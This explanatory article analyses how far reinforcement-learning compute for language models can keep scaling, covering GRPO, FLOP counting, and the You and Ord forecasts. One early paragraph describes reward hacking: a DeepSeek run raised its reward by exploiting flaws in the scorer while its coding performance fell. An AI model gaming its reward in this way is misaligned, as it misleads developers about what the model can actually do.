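# Limits on scaling reinforcement-learning compute for language models, and what sets the pace after them

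## Reinforcement-learning training and how its compute is counted

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage in training a large language model. The model attempts tasks, a checking procedure scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL became a major stage in 2024 and 2025, when developers began to use it for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The computing power (compute) used for RL then grew far faster than the compute used for training as a whole, mainly because it started from a tiny base. This faster growth cannot continue indefinitely. Researchers disagree about when it will end and what will set the pace of improvement afterwards. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they count as RL compute and what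 they mean by a limit on it.

### From text predictor to reasoning model

Training begins with pre-training, in which a network with random weights processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each next one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most compute-intensive stage of building a model. The resulting base model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model on a much smaller set of requests with good answers, teaching it to reproduce the answers token by token.

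RL usually comes after SFT, and it needs no worked answers for the model to copy. The model writes its own attempts, and only the score comes from outside. In RL from human feedback, the older variant, the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Reasoning models depend mostly on automatic checks of whether the final number matches the known answer or the code passes its tests. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "RL with verifiable rewards" for training that uses such checks. An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the check that scores the result.

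Developers have practical reasons to prefer automatic checks. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) cites the risk that errors from a learned reward model would swamp the training signal. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, worried about reward hacking, in which a model's scores rise because it exploits flaws in the scorer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an example of a run in which the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

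The three-stage order is a simplification, because developers can alternate between fine-tuning and RL. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand examples, ran RL, used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 new fine-tuning examples, fine-tuned again, and ran RL a second time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) finds a similar alternation in the reports on the Qwen3 models. RL compute includes all the RL stages that lead to the finished model but excludes earlier research experiments. Total training compute also includes pre-training and the rest of post-training.

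A developer can skip SFT, as DeepSeek did with its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Pre-training is much harder to skip, because a model with random weights would almost never solve a problem by luck, and so would almost never receive a reward to learn from. Stronger pre-trained models also learn faster than weaker ones because, as Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* points out, they receive rewards more often early in training.

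### One step of RL

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a convenient example because DeepSeek published the settings. At each training step, the program draws 32 questions from the training set, and the current model generates 16 complete attempts at each, for a total of 512. Each attempt, called a rollout, includes the reasoning, the answer, and any tool use. DeepSeek limited rollouts to 32,768 tokens and doubled that limit for roughly the last fifth of the run.

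Fixed rules then score every rollout, with one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. A raw score says little by itself, since a correct answer to an easy question is no achievement. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), therefore compares each rollout with the other 15 attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

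If 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, the correctness reward (1 or 0) has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Ignoring any other rewards, each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be about +3.9, so a rarer success is reinforced more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, regardless of how much compute was used to generate it.

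The step ends with an update, in which the program changes the weights to make the tokens in rollouts with positive advantages more probable and the tokens in the others less probable. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a useful step or a mistake. To keep the change small, GRPO caps how much any token's shift in probability can count towards the update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model, which is an earlier frozen copy of the model.

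Real systems relax this sequence to run faster. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512, one for each update, so most updates used rollouts from a slightly outdated version of the model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, went further and ran generation and training at the same time on separate groups of chips. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates, which used about 5.3 million rollouts. Its average score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

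### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point arithmetic operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out the approximation that most later studies use. Running a model forward takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generation model, explains that the backward pass requires twice as much compute because it calculates gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer.

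"Parameter" here means active parameter, one that the model uses to process a given token. Many large models send each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, the base of DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for any one token, so 37 billion is the figure used in the formula.

In RL, the model first generates a rollout, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The training program then processes the same tokens, which takes another 6. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore counts 8 FLOP per parameter for each token of a rollout.

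An RL run might train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 1 million problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and 10,000 tokens per rollout, for a total of 160 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, the run would use about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of it for generation. Pre-training the same model on 10 trillion tokens, at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, would use 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The RL run would therefore use about 2% as much compute as pre-training, and would have to grow 47-fold to match it, through more problems, more rollouts per problem, longer rollouts or a mixture.

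Published figures do not all follow this convention. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) counts 6 and leaves generation out. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also used 6 for a quick estimate in May 2025. In the other direction, the penalty for drifting from the reference model requires a forward pass through that model, which brings the count to 10, and some programs spend another pass on recomputing the probabilities under the version that generated the rollout. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives both figures, 10 and 12. For the example run the choice makes a factor of two:

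| What the count includes | FLOP per active parameter per token | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Training update only | 6 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Generation and update | 8 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Also a reference model | 10 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Also a separate pass for the old probabilities | 12 | 1.9 × 10²³ |

All four rows assume that the program trains on every token it generates, but often it doesn't. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) therefore counts generated and trained tokens separately, at 2 FLOP per parameter for each sampled token and 6 for each token in an update. In a run that *Divergent Paths* (2026) analyses, the program discarded every group whose rollouts all had the same reward, and generation (including the reading of prompts) took 89% of the compute. The run's total compute was therefore a little over 2 FLOP per parameter for each token handled in generation, and the standard figure of 8 would have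 overstated it more than threefold.

The simple rule also leaves out two uses of compute. Scoring takes almost none when a program compares two numbers, but a language model acting as judge needs its own forward passes. Long rollouts matter more, because attention, the operation that relates each new token to all the tokens before it, takes more compute as the length grows. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the attention term because they worked with contexts of about a thousand tokens. On their formula, for a model of standard shape whose internal vectors have 10,000 entries, attention adds about 8% at 10,000 tokens and about 55% at 65,536. An RL estimate from the rule of 8 is accurate to within about a factor of two, provided the training run uses most of what it generates.

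### GPU-hours and logarithmic axes

Developers often report GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Khatri and colleagues measure their RL runs this way. GPU-hours are close to what a developer pays for, but the number needed for the same computation depends on the chip, the numerical precision and how fully the software uses the hardware. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses FLOP for this reason.

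An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, but real programs achieve only a fraction of that, called the utilisation. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 GPU-hours yield about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, while at 10%, 200,000 GPU-hours yield about 0.7 × 10²³, a third less from twice the GPU-hours. RL is especially prone to such reversals because models generate text one token at a time, and generation can take up most of the running time even when it accounts for a quarter of the operations. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats FLOP as the better unit for comparing ways to divide compute between training stages, and running time as the better measure of actual cost.

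Charts of either unit nearly always use a logarithmic axis, on which each equal distance multiplies compute by the same factor. One reason is that training runs differ enormously in size. You's 2025 estimates ranged from below 10²⁰ FLOP for the RL stage of one small model to above 10²⁶ for the largest training runs, so an ordinary axis would show all but the largest runs near zero. The other reason is that performance gains tend to depend on the factor by which compute grows. Shen and colleagues trained small models to solve chess puzzles and found that each tenfold increase in RL compute raised the success rate by a roughly fixed amount, except near saturation.

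A straight line on such a chart means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same gain, so each of these gains requires ten times as much additional compute as the one before. If a tenfold increase adds 5 percentage points, going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP requires 9 × 10²² additional FLOP, and the next 5 points require 9 × 10²³.

### Three meanings of a limit

People who say that RL compute is near its limit may have any of three things in mind.

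One limit is the share of a developer's training compute that RL can take. If RL accounts for 2% of the total, a developer could in principle increase it 50-fold by moving everything over to it. If RL already accounts for 50%, reallocation can at most double it. The catch-up is the point at which RL compute is about as large as pre-training compute. Beyond it, RL compute can't grow much faster than total training compute, which by You's estimate grows about fourfold a year. His estimate counts physical operations, which grow through higher spending, better chips and longer runs. Gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the compute needed for a given performance, are additional.

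Inefficient use of hardware can also limit RL. Chips that wait for the slowest rollout to finish still use up GPU-hours. Better software can get more FLOP from the same machines without changing RL's share of them.

Then there is the performance that RL compute can buy. Khatri and colleagues describe it with an S-shaped curve, for a fixed model and a fixed set of training data:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

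R(C) is the success rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A is the performance ceiling, the success rate the run approaches as compute grows without limit. They found that A differs between RL methods, so a ceiling applies to a particular combination of method, model and tasks. A is also hard to measure, because Shen and colleagues note that it can be determined only from a run long enough for the curve to flatten, and most of their runs stopped well before that.

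Views differ on what will stop large increases in RL compute from producing large improvements, and on what will set the pace after that. You argues that the limit is the supply of computers, because RL will catch up with the largest training runs and then grow only as fast as they do. Others think each further tenfold increase will bring too little improvement to justify its cost, even if the chips are available. A third group disagrees and expects better methods to keep RL worth scaling, either by raising the ceiling on performance or by reaching it with less compute. Some also think developers will run short of suitable training tasks before they run short of chips.

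## The forecast that reinforcement learning will catch up with total training compute

Josh You made the argument about the supply of computers in a May 2025 article for Epoch AI. OpenAI had just released o3, a reasoning model that apparently used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, released about four months earlier. He thought the largest training runs probably used less than 1,000 times as much compute as RL did, so a few more tenfold jumps would close the gap. Since compute for the largest runs was growing only about fourfold a year, he expected RL compute growth to slow to roughly that rate within a year or so.

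The argument hardly depends on how RL works, and would apply to any stage of training whose compute started small and grew faster than the total. It depends on three numbers: how fast RL compute is growing, how far it is below the total compute of the largest training runs, and how fast that total is growing. The growth rate of RL compute comes from a single OpenAI chart, and OpenAI did not explain what the chart's horizontal axis measured.

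### Reading the o3 chart

OpenAI showed the chart in the livestream that launched o3 in April 2025. It plots scores on the AIME mathematics competition against compute for several versions of o1 and o3, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of the final o1. The presenters did not say whether they meant RL compute or total training compute. If they meant total compute, the chart would not give the growth rate for RL compute that You's forecast starts from.

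The points at the left-hand end of the axis are You's reason for reading it as RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and scores around 25% on AIME. A language model trained from scratch on so little total compute would probably be hopeless at AIME. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives an average of 12% on the 2024 competition for GPT-4o, a finished model without reasoning training. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would also have trained many versions of o1 with most of their pre-training missing, which would be strange. If it shows RL compute, the points could be snapshots from RL runs that began with a fully pre-trained model.

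OpenAI's wording supports him. In its 2024 post introducing o1, the company wrote that performance improves with "more reinforcement learning (train-time compute)", so it was already using the two terms interchangeably. When o3 came out, OpenAI (2025) described "retracing the scaling path—this time in RL" and claimed an additional order of magnitude in training compute. Together, these statements make it very likely that the increase refers to RL compute. They don't establish what OpenAI counted, such as whether it included the compute used to generate rollouts that the training program later discarded. The ratio between the two models also doesn't give the absolute amount of compute for either.

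### The distance to the largest runs

To estimate an absolute amount, You used DeepSeek-R1, whose RL stage Epoch AI had put at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. He considered R1 a reasonable stand-in for o1 because the two had similar benchmark scores. The comparison is loose, though. OpenAI charged much more to run o1, which suggests a larger model and therefore more compute per token of RL. DeepSeek had fewer chips and more reason to save compute, but OpenAI had worked on reasoning models for longer, so either company could have had the more efficient method. If o1 used as much RL compute as R1, o3 used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for RL, at a time when the largest training runs were above 10²⁶ FLOP.

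In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had described the same gap in dollars. He wrote that all developers were spending only small amounts on RL, that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions. He called the situation a "crossover point", a short period in which several companies could produce good reasoning models because anyone with a strong pre-trained model could afford the RL. He wrote that this period would end as everyone's RL spending rose.

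Amodei also judged R1 and o1 to be of similar scale, which supports You's choice of stand-in, though he had direct knowledge only of Anthropic's spending. It's unclear whether his dollar figures referred to particular models or were only illustrative.

Amodei's spending targets can be converted into FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost around $6 million at typical rental prices, so You calculates that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An RL run on that budget would have been among the largest training runs in existence. An increase from $1 million to $1 billion is three orders of magnitude, about the same as the gap You found in FLOP. So Amodei, who was optimistic about RL, was describing a scale-up that would use up most or all of the room You thought was available.

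The essay's figure of about fourfold a year is easy to confuse with You's. It is Amodei's guess at how quickly the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls as algorithms and hardware become more efficient, while You's figure is for growth in the number of operations in the largest runs.

### Calculating the date

Call RL compute R and the compute of the largest training run F, and suppose that they grow by g_R and g_F orders of magnitude a year. After t years they will have reached R × 10^(g_R × t) and F × 10^(g_F × t). Setting these equal and solving for t gives:

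years to catch-up = log₁₀(F ÷ R) ÷ (g_R − g_F)

The numerator is the gap between RL compute and the largest training runs, in orders of magnitude, and the denominator is how much that gap shrinks each year. Here R is 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the figure for DeepSeek-R1, and F is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an estimate for xAI's Grok 3, one of the largest models of early 2025. F is then about 770 times R, a gap of 2.9 orders of magnitude.

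If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows by 3 orders of magnitude a year. The largest training runs grow fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, so RL gains 2.4 orders of magnitude a year on them and catches up in about 1.2 years. Catching up takes 0.85 years if each tenfold increase takes three months, and 1.6 years if it takes five. Counting from R1's release in January 2025, RL would catch up in about November 2025 at the three-month pace, April 2026 at the four-month pace, or August 2026 at the five-month pace.

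The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the starting values, which limits the effect of errors in them. If the RL compute behind o1 was ten times higher or lower than R1's, the date moves by only five months. The growth rate of the largest runs also has little effect. If they grew fivefold a year instead of fourfold, the time to catch up would rise from 1.2 years to 1.25.

The formula's result also depends on which training run RL compute is compared with, and You uses the largest run by any developer. R1's RL compute was already about a fifth of the pre-training compute of its base model, so at the same growth rates DeepSeek would have closed that smaller gap in three or four months. After that, DeepSeek could have continued to scale RL quickly only by raising its total training compute towards the level of the largest runs, if it could get the chips. A company that already trains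 at that level can't extend its RL scaling by catching up in this way.

### The cost of another tenfold increase

RL compute grew quickly at first partly because the increases added little to total training compute. Suppose a developer holds pre-training compute fixed and increases RL compute tenfold, starting from a fraction r of pre-training compute. Total training compute then grows by a factor of (1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r), which is close to 1 when r is small and approaches 10 when r is large. The last column of the table shows how long a developer would wait for that much extra compute if its total grew fourfold a year.

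| RL compute before the tenfold increase | Total training compute multiplied by | Time needed at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pre-training | 1.09 | under 1 month |
| 10% of pre-training | 1.8 | 5 months |
| Equal to pre-training | 5.5 | 15 months |
| 10 times pre-training | 9.2 | 19 months |

With RL at 1% of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase adds 9% to total training compute, which a developer might hardly notice. Going from 10% to parity is a larger increase but would still take only about five months, close to the pace that You saw between o1 and o3. The next tenfold increase would take fifteen months. The slowdown would therefore begin a little before RL catches up, and most of it would come soon after.

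A developer could also shift compute from pre-training to RL. Raising RL's share of a fixed budget from 1% to 50% multiplies RL compute by 50 and cuts pre-training roughly in half. Going on to 90% multiplies RL compute by only another 1.8 and cuts pre-training to a fifth of its level at 50%. That second cut may be tolerable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates very roughly that the new reasoning methods allowed developers to reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. But the developer can make this shift only once. After RL reaches 90% of the budget, giving up pre-training altogether would add only 11% to RL compute.

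So RL can come to dominate training without escaping the limit. Dan Roberts, a researcher at OpenAI, predicted something like this in a talk that Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI* (2025) transcribes in Chinese. He showed a chart, which he called schematic, in which GPT-4o's training compute was all pre-training, o1 added some RL, o3 added a little more, and RL eventually dwarfed everything else. He borrowed a well-known slide by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which pre-training is a cake and RL the cherry on top, and said OpenAI wanted to crush the cake with an enormous cherry. If pre-training stays the same size, nearly all the compute for RL has to be new. Roberts said OpenAI would get it by raising $500 billion and putting up buildings full of computers in Abilene, Texas. That would increase total compute, whose growth You expects to set the pace.

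You's forecast is that RL compute will keep growing, but more slowly. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year. At fourfold a year, RL compute would still increase 64-fold in three years, but each tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four. He is less sure how this would affect the models. Progress in reasoning might slow too, but he allows that better data and algorithms may have caused most of the improvement so far, in which case progress could remain fast. Neither outcome would be evidence for or against his forecast of compute growth.

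### One observed step

RL's growth rate is the weakest of the three numbers because it comes from a single pair of models. The four-month gap between them is also uncertain. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, seven months before o3. But Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending lists a preview of o3 from December 2024, only three months after o1-preview. The growth rate depends on the time between the training runs, but OpenAI has not published their dates, and release dates only show when the company chose to put out a product.

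This uncertainty changes the forecast considerably. If RL compute grows tenfold every seven months, it closes the gap with the largest runs by only 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. Starting from January 2025, it would take 2.6 years to catch up, until the second half of 2027. You's range of three to five months doesn't include a seven-month interval.

There's also reason to doubt that the pace would hold, because the step from o1 to o3 probably came while RL was still a small part of total training compute and cost little to multiply. Later steps need larger clusters or longer runs, more tasks, and more testing before a company commits to the full run. A company may well manage one tenfold increase in four months but need much longer for a third.

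The September 2025 article on GPT-5 used nearly the same pace as the earlier forecast, tenfold every four months, but applied it to all post-training, which here is mostly RL but includes fine-tuning. The article argues that such growth probably couldn't last "much more than a year". In May, You had also expected a slowdown within about a year, so the article's deadline was several months later. The article also says that, until reasoning methods arrived around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From that ratio, tenfold growth every four months would have brought post-training level with pre-training by the middle of 2025. The numbers are all approximate, but they are inconsistent unless the real growth was slower or began from a lower level, either of which would delay the catch-up.

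The article's explanation of GPT-5 supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less total compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, by putting more post-training on a smaller pre-trained model. By its account, OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could in the time available, and going further would have required more experiments or more data than it had. Epoch AI is inferring this from outside the company, but if it is right, time, data and experiments limited RL while OpenAI still had compute to spare. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, gave a compatible account in a 2026 interview. According to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, he said the industry had significantly scaled up RL, and that the main constraints on taking it into new fields were finding the right data and people with the right expertise.

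These difficulties affect the forecast's date more than its logic. If RL compute grows more slowly than You assumed, it will reach the level of the largest runs later, but it still can't outgrow them indefinitely. The difficulties do weaken the forecast's explanation of what will slow RL down, because growth in RL compute might fall to fourfold a year well before it catches up.

### Research costs and compute from elsewhere

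All of these figures refer to final training runs, which use only a small part of AI companies' research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, and models that were never released. The error bars are wide, and the shares are of spending, so they may not match the shares of operations. Still, final runs took less than half of the spending at all three companies, which are quite different from one another.

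You thought research costs might be a problem for RL, because developers may have to run many experiments in parallel to find out which tasks, reward models and training methods work. If those costs stayed high, less would be left for the final run. But pre-training needs experiments too, and the fourfold trend describes final runs that companies paid for after doing their research. Only the experiments RL needs beyond what pre-training needs would change the forecast. If they made the largest affordable RL run three times smaller than the largest affordable pre-training run, RL would reach its limit about two and a half months earlier, assuming its compute grows tenfold every four months. You expected the difference to shrink as the methods matured.

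The same figures can support an objection to the forecast. If 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to uses other than the final run, the company could move some of it into that run and let RL grow faster than fourfold a year even after the catch-up. It could also take chips from inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, including final runs, and about $1.8 billion on inference.

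Moving all the research compute into final runs would have made them about ten times larger, or about fourteen times larger with all the inference compute added. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would use up even the larger increase in less than five months, and OpenAI would have no compute left for experiments or customers. A more realistic shift, from 9.6% to 30% of research compute, would triple the final runs. That equals about ten months of growth at the ordinary rate of fourfold a year, so it would delay the slowdown, but a company can't keep making such shifts.

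Companies may not want to move compute in that direction. They use experiments to find out which RL methods are worth scaling, and inference earns much of the money that pays for chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that the leading company will shift compute from pre-training and outside customers to post-training, but also to synthetic data and research. In that forecast, research experiments use 35% of the company's compute, more than training runs do.

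A company can also buy more compute overall. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Each dollar also buys more operations as chips improve, so OpenAI's supply of compute may grow more than threefold, though this is still far less than a thousandfold a year. Once a company has shifted as much compute to RL as it is willing to, its RL runs can grow only about as fast as its total supply.

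## The case that more reinforcement-learning compute buys too little

You's forecast, which is about how fast RL compute can grow, leaves open how much the extra compute improves models. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, addressed that question in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). He argues that RL produced large gains for little compute only because developers started from almost none. By his estimate, matching the gain from an increase in inference compute takes a far larger increase in RL compute. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, he expects most further improvement to come from inference scaling, in which models reason for longer on each question. Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use.

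### The slopes of the o1 and o3 charts

When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of AIME scores, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute, which the model uses to answer. The compute axes are logarithmic and span a factor of about 100. On both charts, the points lie close to a straight line, presumably the middle of an S-curve. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute.

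The gain is 30 points per tenfold increase in inference compute and 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, and Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope. On that approximation, a gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more RL compute, and ten times more RL compute is worth about three times more inference compute.

The figure of 10,000 is rounded. At exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times more RL. Ord also checks the rule against OpenAI's launch chart for o3, where four orders of magnitude of RL took the score from about 26% to 88%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take about 7,400 times more. The two results roughly support the rule, but three of the four orders of magnitude on the o3 chart come from o1's training, so the second chart is only partly a new test. Both charts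 also cover a single mathematics competition. The inference slope has wider support, since Ord finds about the same one for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another set of AIME-style problems and for several OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1.

Ord also checks his rule by comparing whole models. If o3 had ten times o1's RL compute, it should match o1's scores with about a third of the inference, and on OpenAI's chart it does. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 to reach the same scores on SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Ord notes that this would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but OpenAI hasn't published that number, so this comparison can't confirm the rule. Successive models also differ in their data and methods. If those differences produced some of the reduction in inference,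 RL compute contributed less than Ord estimates.

### Better reasoning and longer reasoning

The RL chart is also ambiguous because it doesn't show how long the model reasoned at each point. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rollouts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training. If o1's rollouts lengthened similarly, part of its improvement along the RL axis came from using more inference compute.

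Ord had tried to separate the two effects a few weeks earlier, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model it started from. He drew a line relating Sonnet 3.7's score to the number of tokens it used. The older model's score fell a little below that line, and he counted the gap as the gain from RL at a fixed length. The rest of the improvement came from longer reasoning, up to 30 times as long.

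| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data and credited each source with about half the gain. They measured RL's contribution by switching off Sonnet 3.7's separate reasoning stage. But they acknowledged that the model still wrote answers about twice as long as the older model's. Ord's method corrects for the extra length.

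Most of the gain from longer reasoning in the last column also depends on RL, which taught the model to make good use of reasoning 30 times as long. Ord agrees, but his point is that collecting most of what RL makes possible means paying for the extra tokens on every question. The evidence is also limited to one early pair of models. Ord would have liked to compare successive generations of reasoning models, but outsiders can't separate the effect of more RL from the effects of everything else a company changed.

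### From a test score to a model generation

Ord then asks how much more RL compute it would take to match the progress that pre-training once delivered. The steps from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 100 times more pre-training compute. He converts that into inference compute using two older estimates. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the November 2025 version of his essay, identifies them as Andy Jones's 2021 study of board games and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. He takes both to imply that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so three orders of magnitude of inference become six of RL, and one GPT-sized step takes 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

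The conversion from training to inference is the weakest part of this case. It comes from board games and from work that predates reasoning models, and the estimates are loose. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, describes the 2023 result as a range, with one to two orders of magnitude more inference needed to save one order of magnitude of training. Ruiloba Portilla also checked the conversion on newer models. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The analysis gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

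Errors of this size have a large effect because they are in an exponent. The table keeps Ord's assumption that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference and varies only the exchange rate between training and inference. The last column uses You's estimate that RL compute can grow about fourfold a year after the catch-up.

| Orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training | Inference equal to 100 times more pre-training | RL equal to 100 times more pre-training | Years at fourfold growth |
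|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100× | 10,000× | 6.6 |
| 1.2 | 250× | 63,000× | 8.0 |
| 1.4 | 630× | 400,000× | 9.3 |
| 1.5 (Ord) | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 10.0 |
| 2.0 | 10,000× | 100,000,000× | 13.3 |

So the figure of a million could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The practical conclusion is less uncertain, because even in the most favourable row, RL would take more than six years to match what pre-training could deliver in 3.3 years at the same rate of growth.

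The estimates in years still depend on two assumptions behind the table. The first is that a slope from a mathematics competition applies to the general improvement between GPT generations, which included knowledge and fluency that AIME doesn't test. The second is that training and inference compute remain interchangeable over such large ranges. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens, and that the return on each extra token depends on both the model and the task, so no single exchange rate between training and inference applies throughout. The larger of two OpenAI models released together gained about five times as much per token as the smaller one on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but less than the smaller one on another benchmark.

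### When RL stops being cheap

Ord attributes companies' large gains from RL, despite its poor scaling, to how little RL compute they started with. In his illustration, the step from o1 to o3 gave OpenAI the same gain as tripling the length of every answer, for about a tenth more training compute. He estimates that by late 2025 the industry had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. By his conversion, that whole increase improved models about as much as one GPT generation.

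Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5. xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had already roughly reached parity. Another millionfold increase would multiply nearly all training costs by a million. Ord calculates that xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips in its data centre with five data centres of the same size.

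Ord and You therefore agree about why cheap scaling ends. You thinks progress might stay fast afterwards if most of it has come from data and algorithms. Ord expects one more large increase in RL before then. In October he wrote that it could grow another tenfold beyond GPT-5, and by the November version he allowed for "10x or 100x". He also changed his closing statement, which first said that developers "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence and now says that they may be losing it.

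That statement assumes that pre-training had stalled too. OpenAI has since published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which reports models' log-perplexity before any RL. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. In this fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster.

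Ord's premise fits the years he was writing about. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that pre-training changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The premise seems to have failed soon afterwards, at least at OpenAI. Ord suspects that the shape of the log-perplexity curve is an artifact of measurement, which is possible because OpenAI used a small sample of text from its own code. Better algorithms and data also lower log-perplexity, so the curve doesn't show that OpenAI found a new way to benefit from more compute. If the curve is accurate, though, inference is not the only route left. The new data don't measure the slope of RL itself.

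### One bit per rollout

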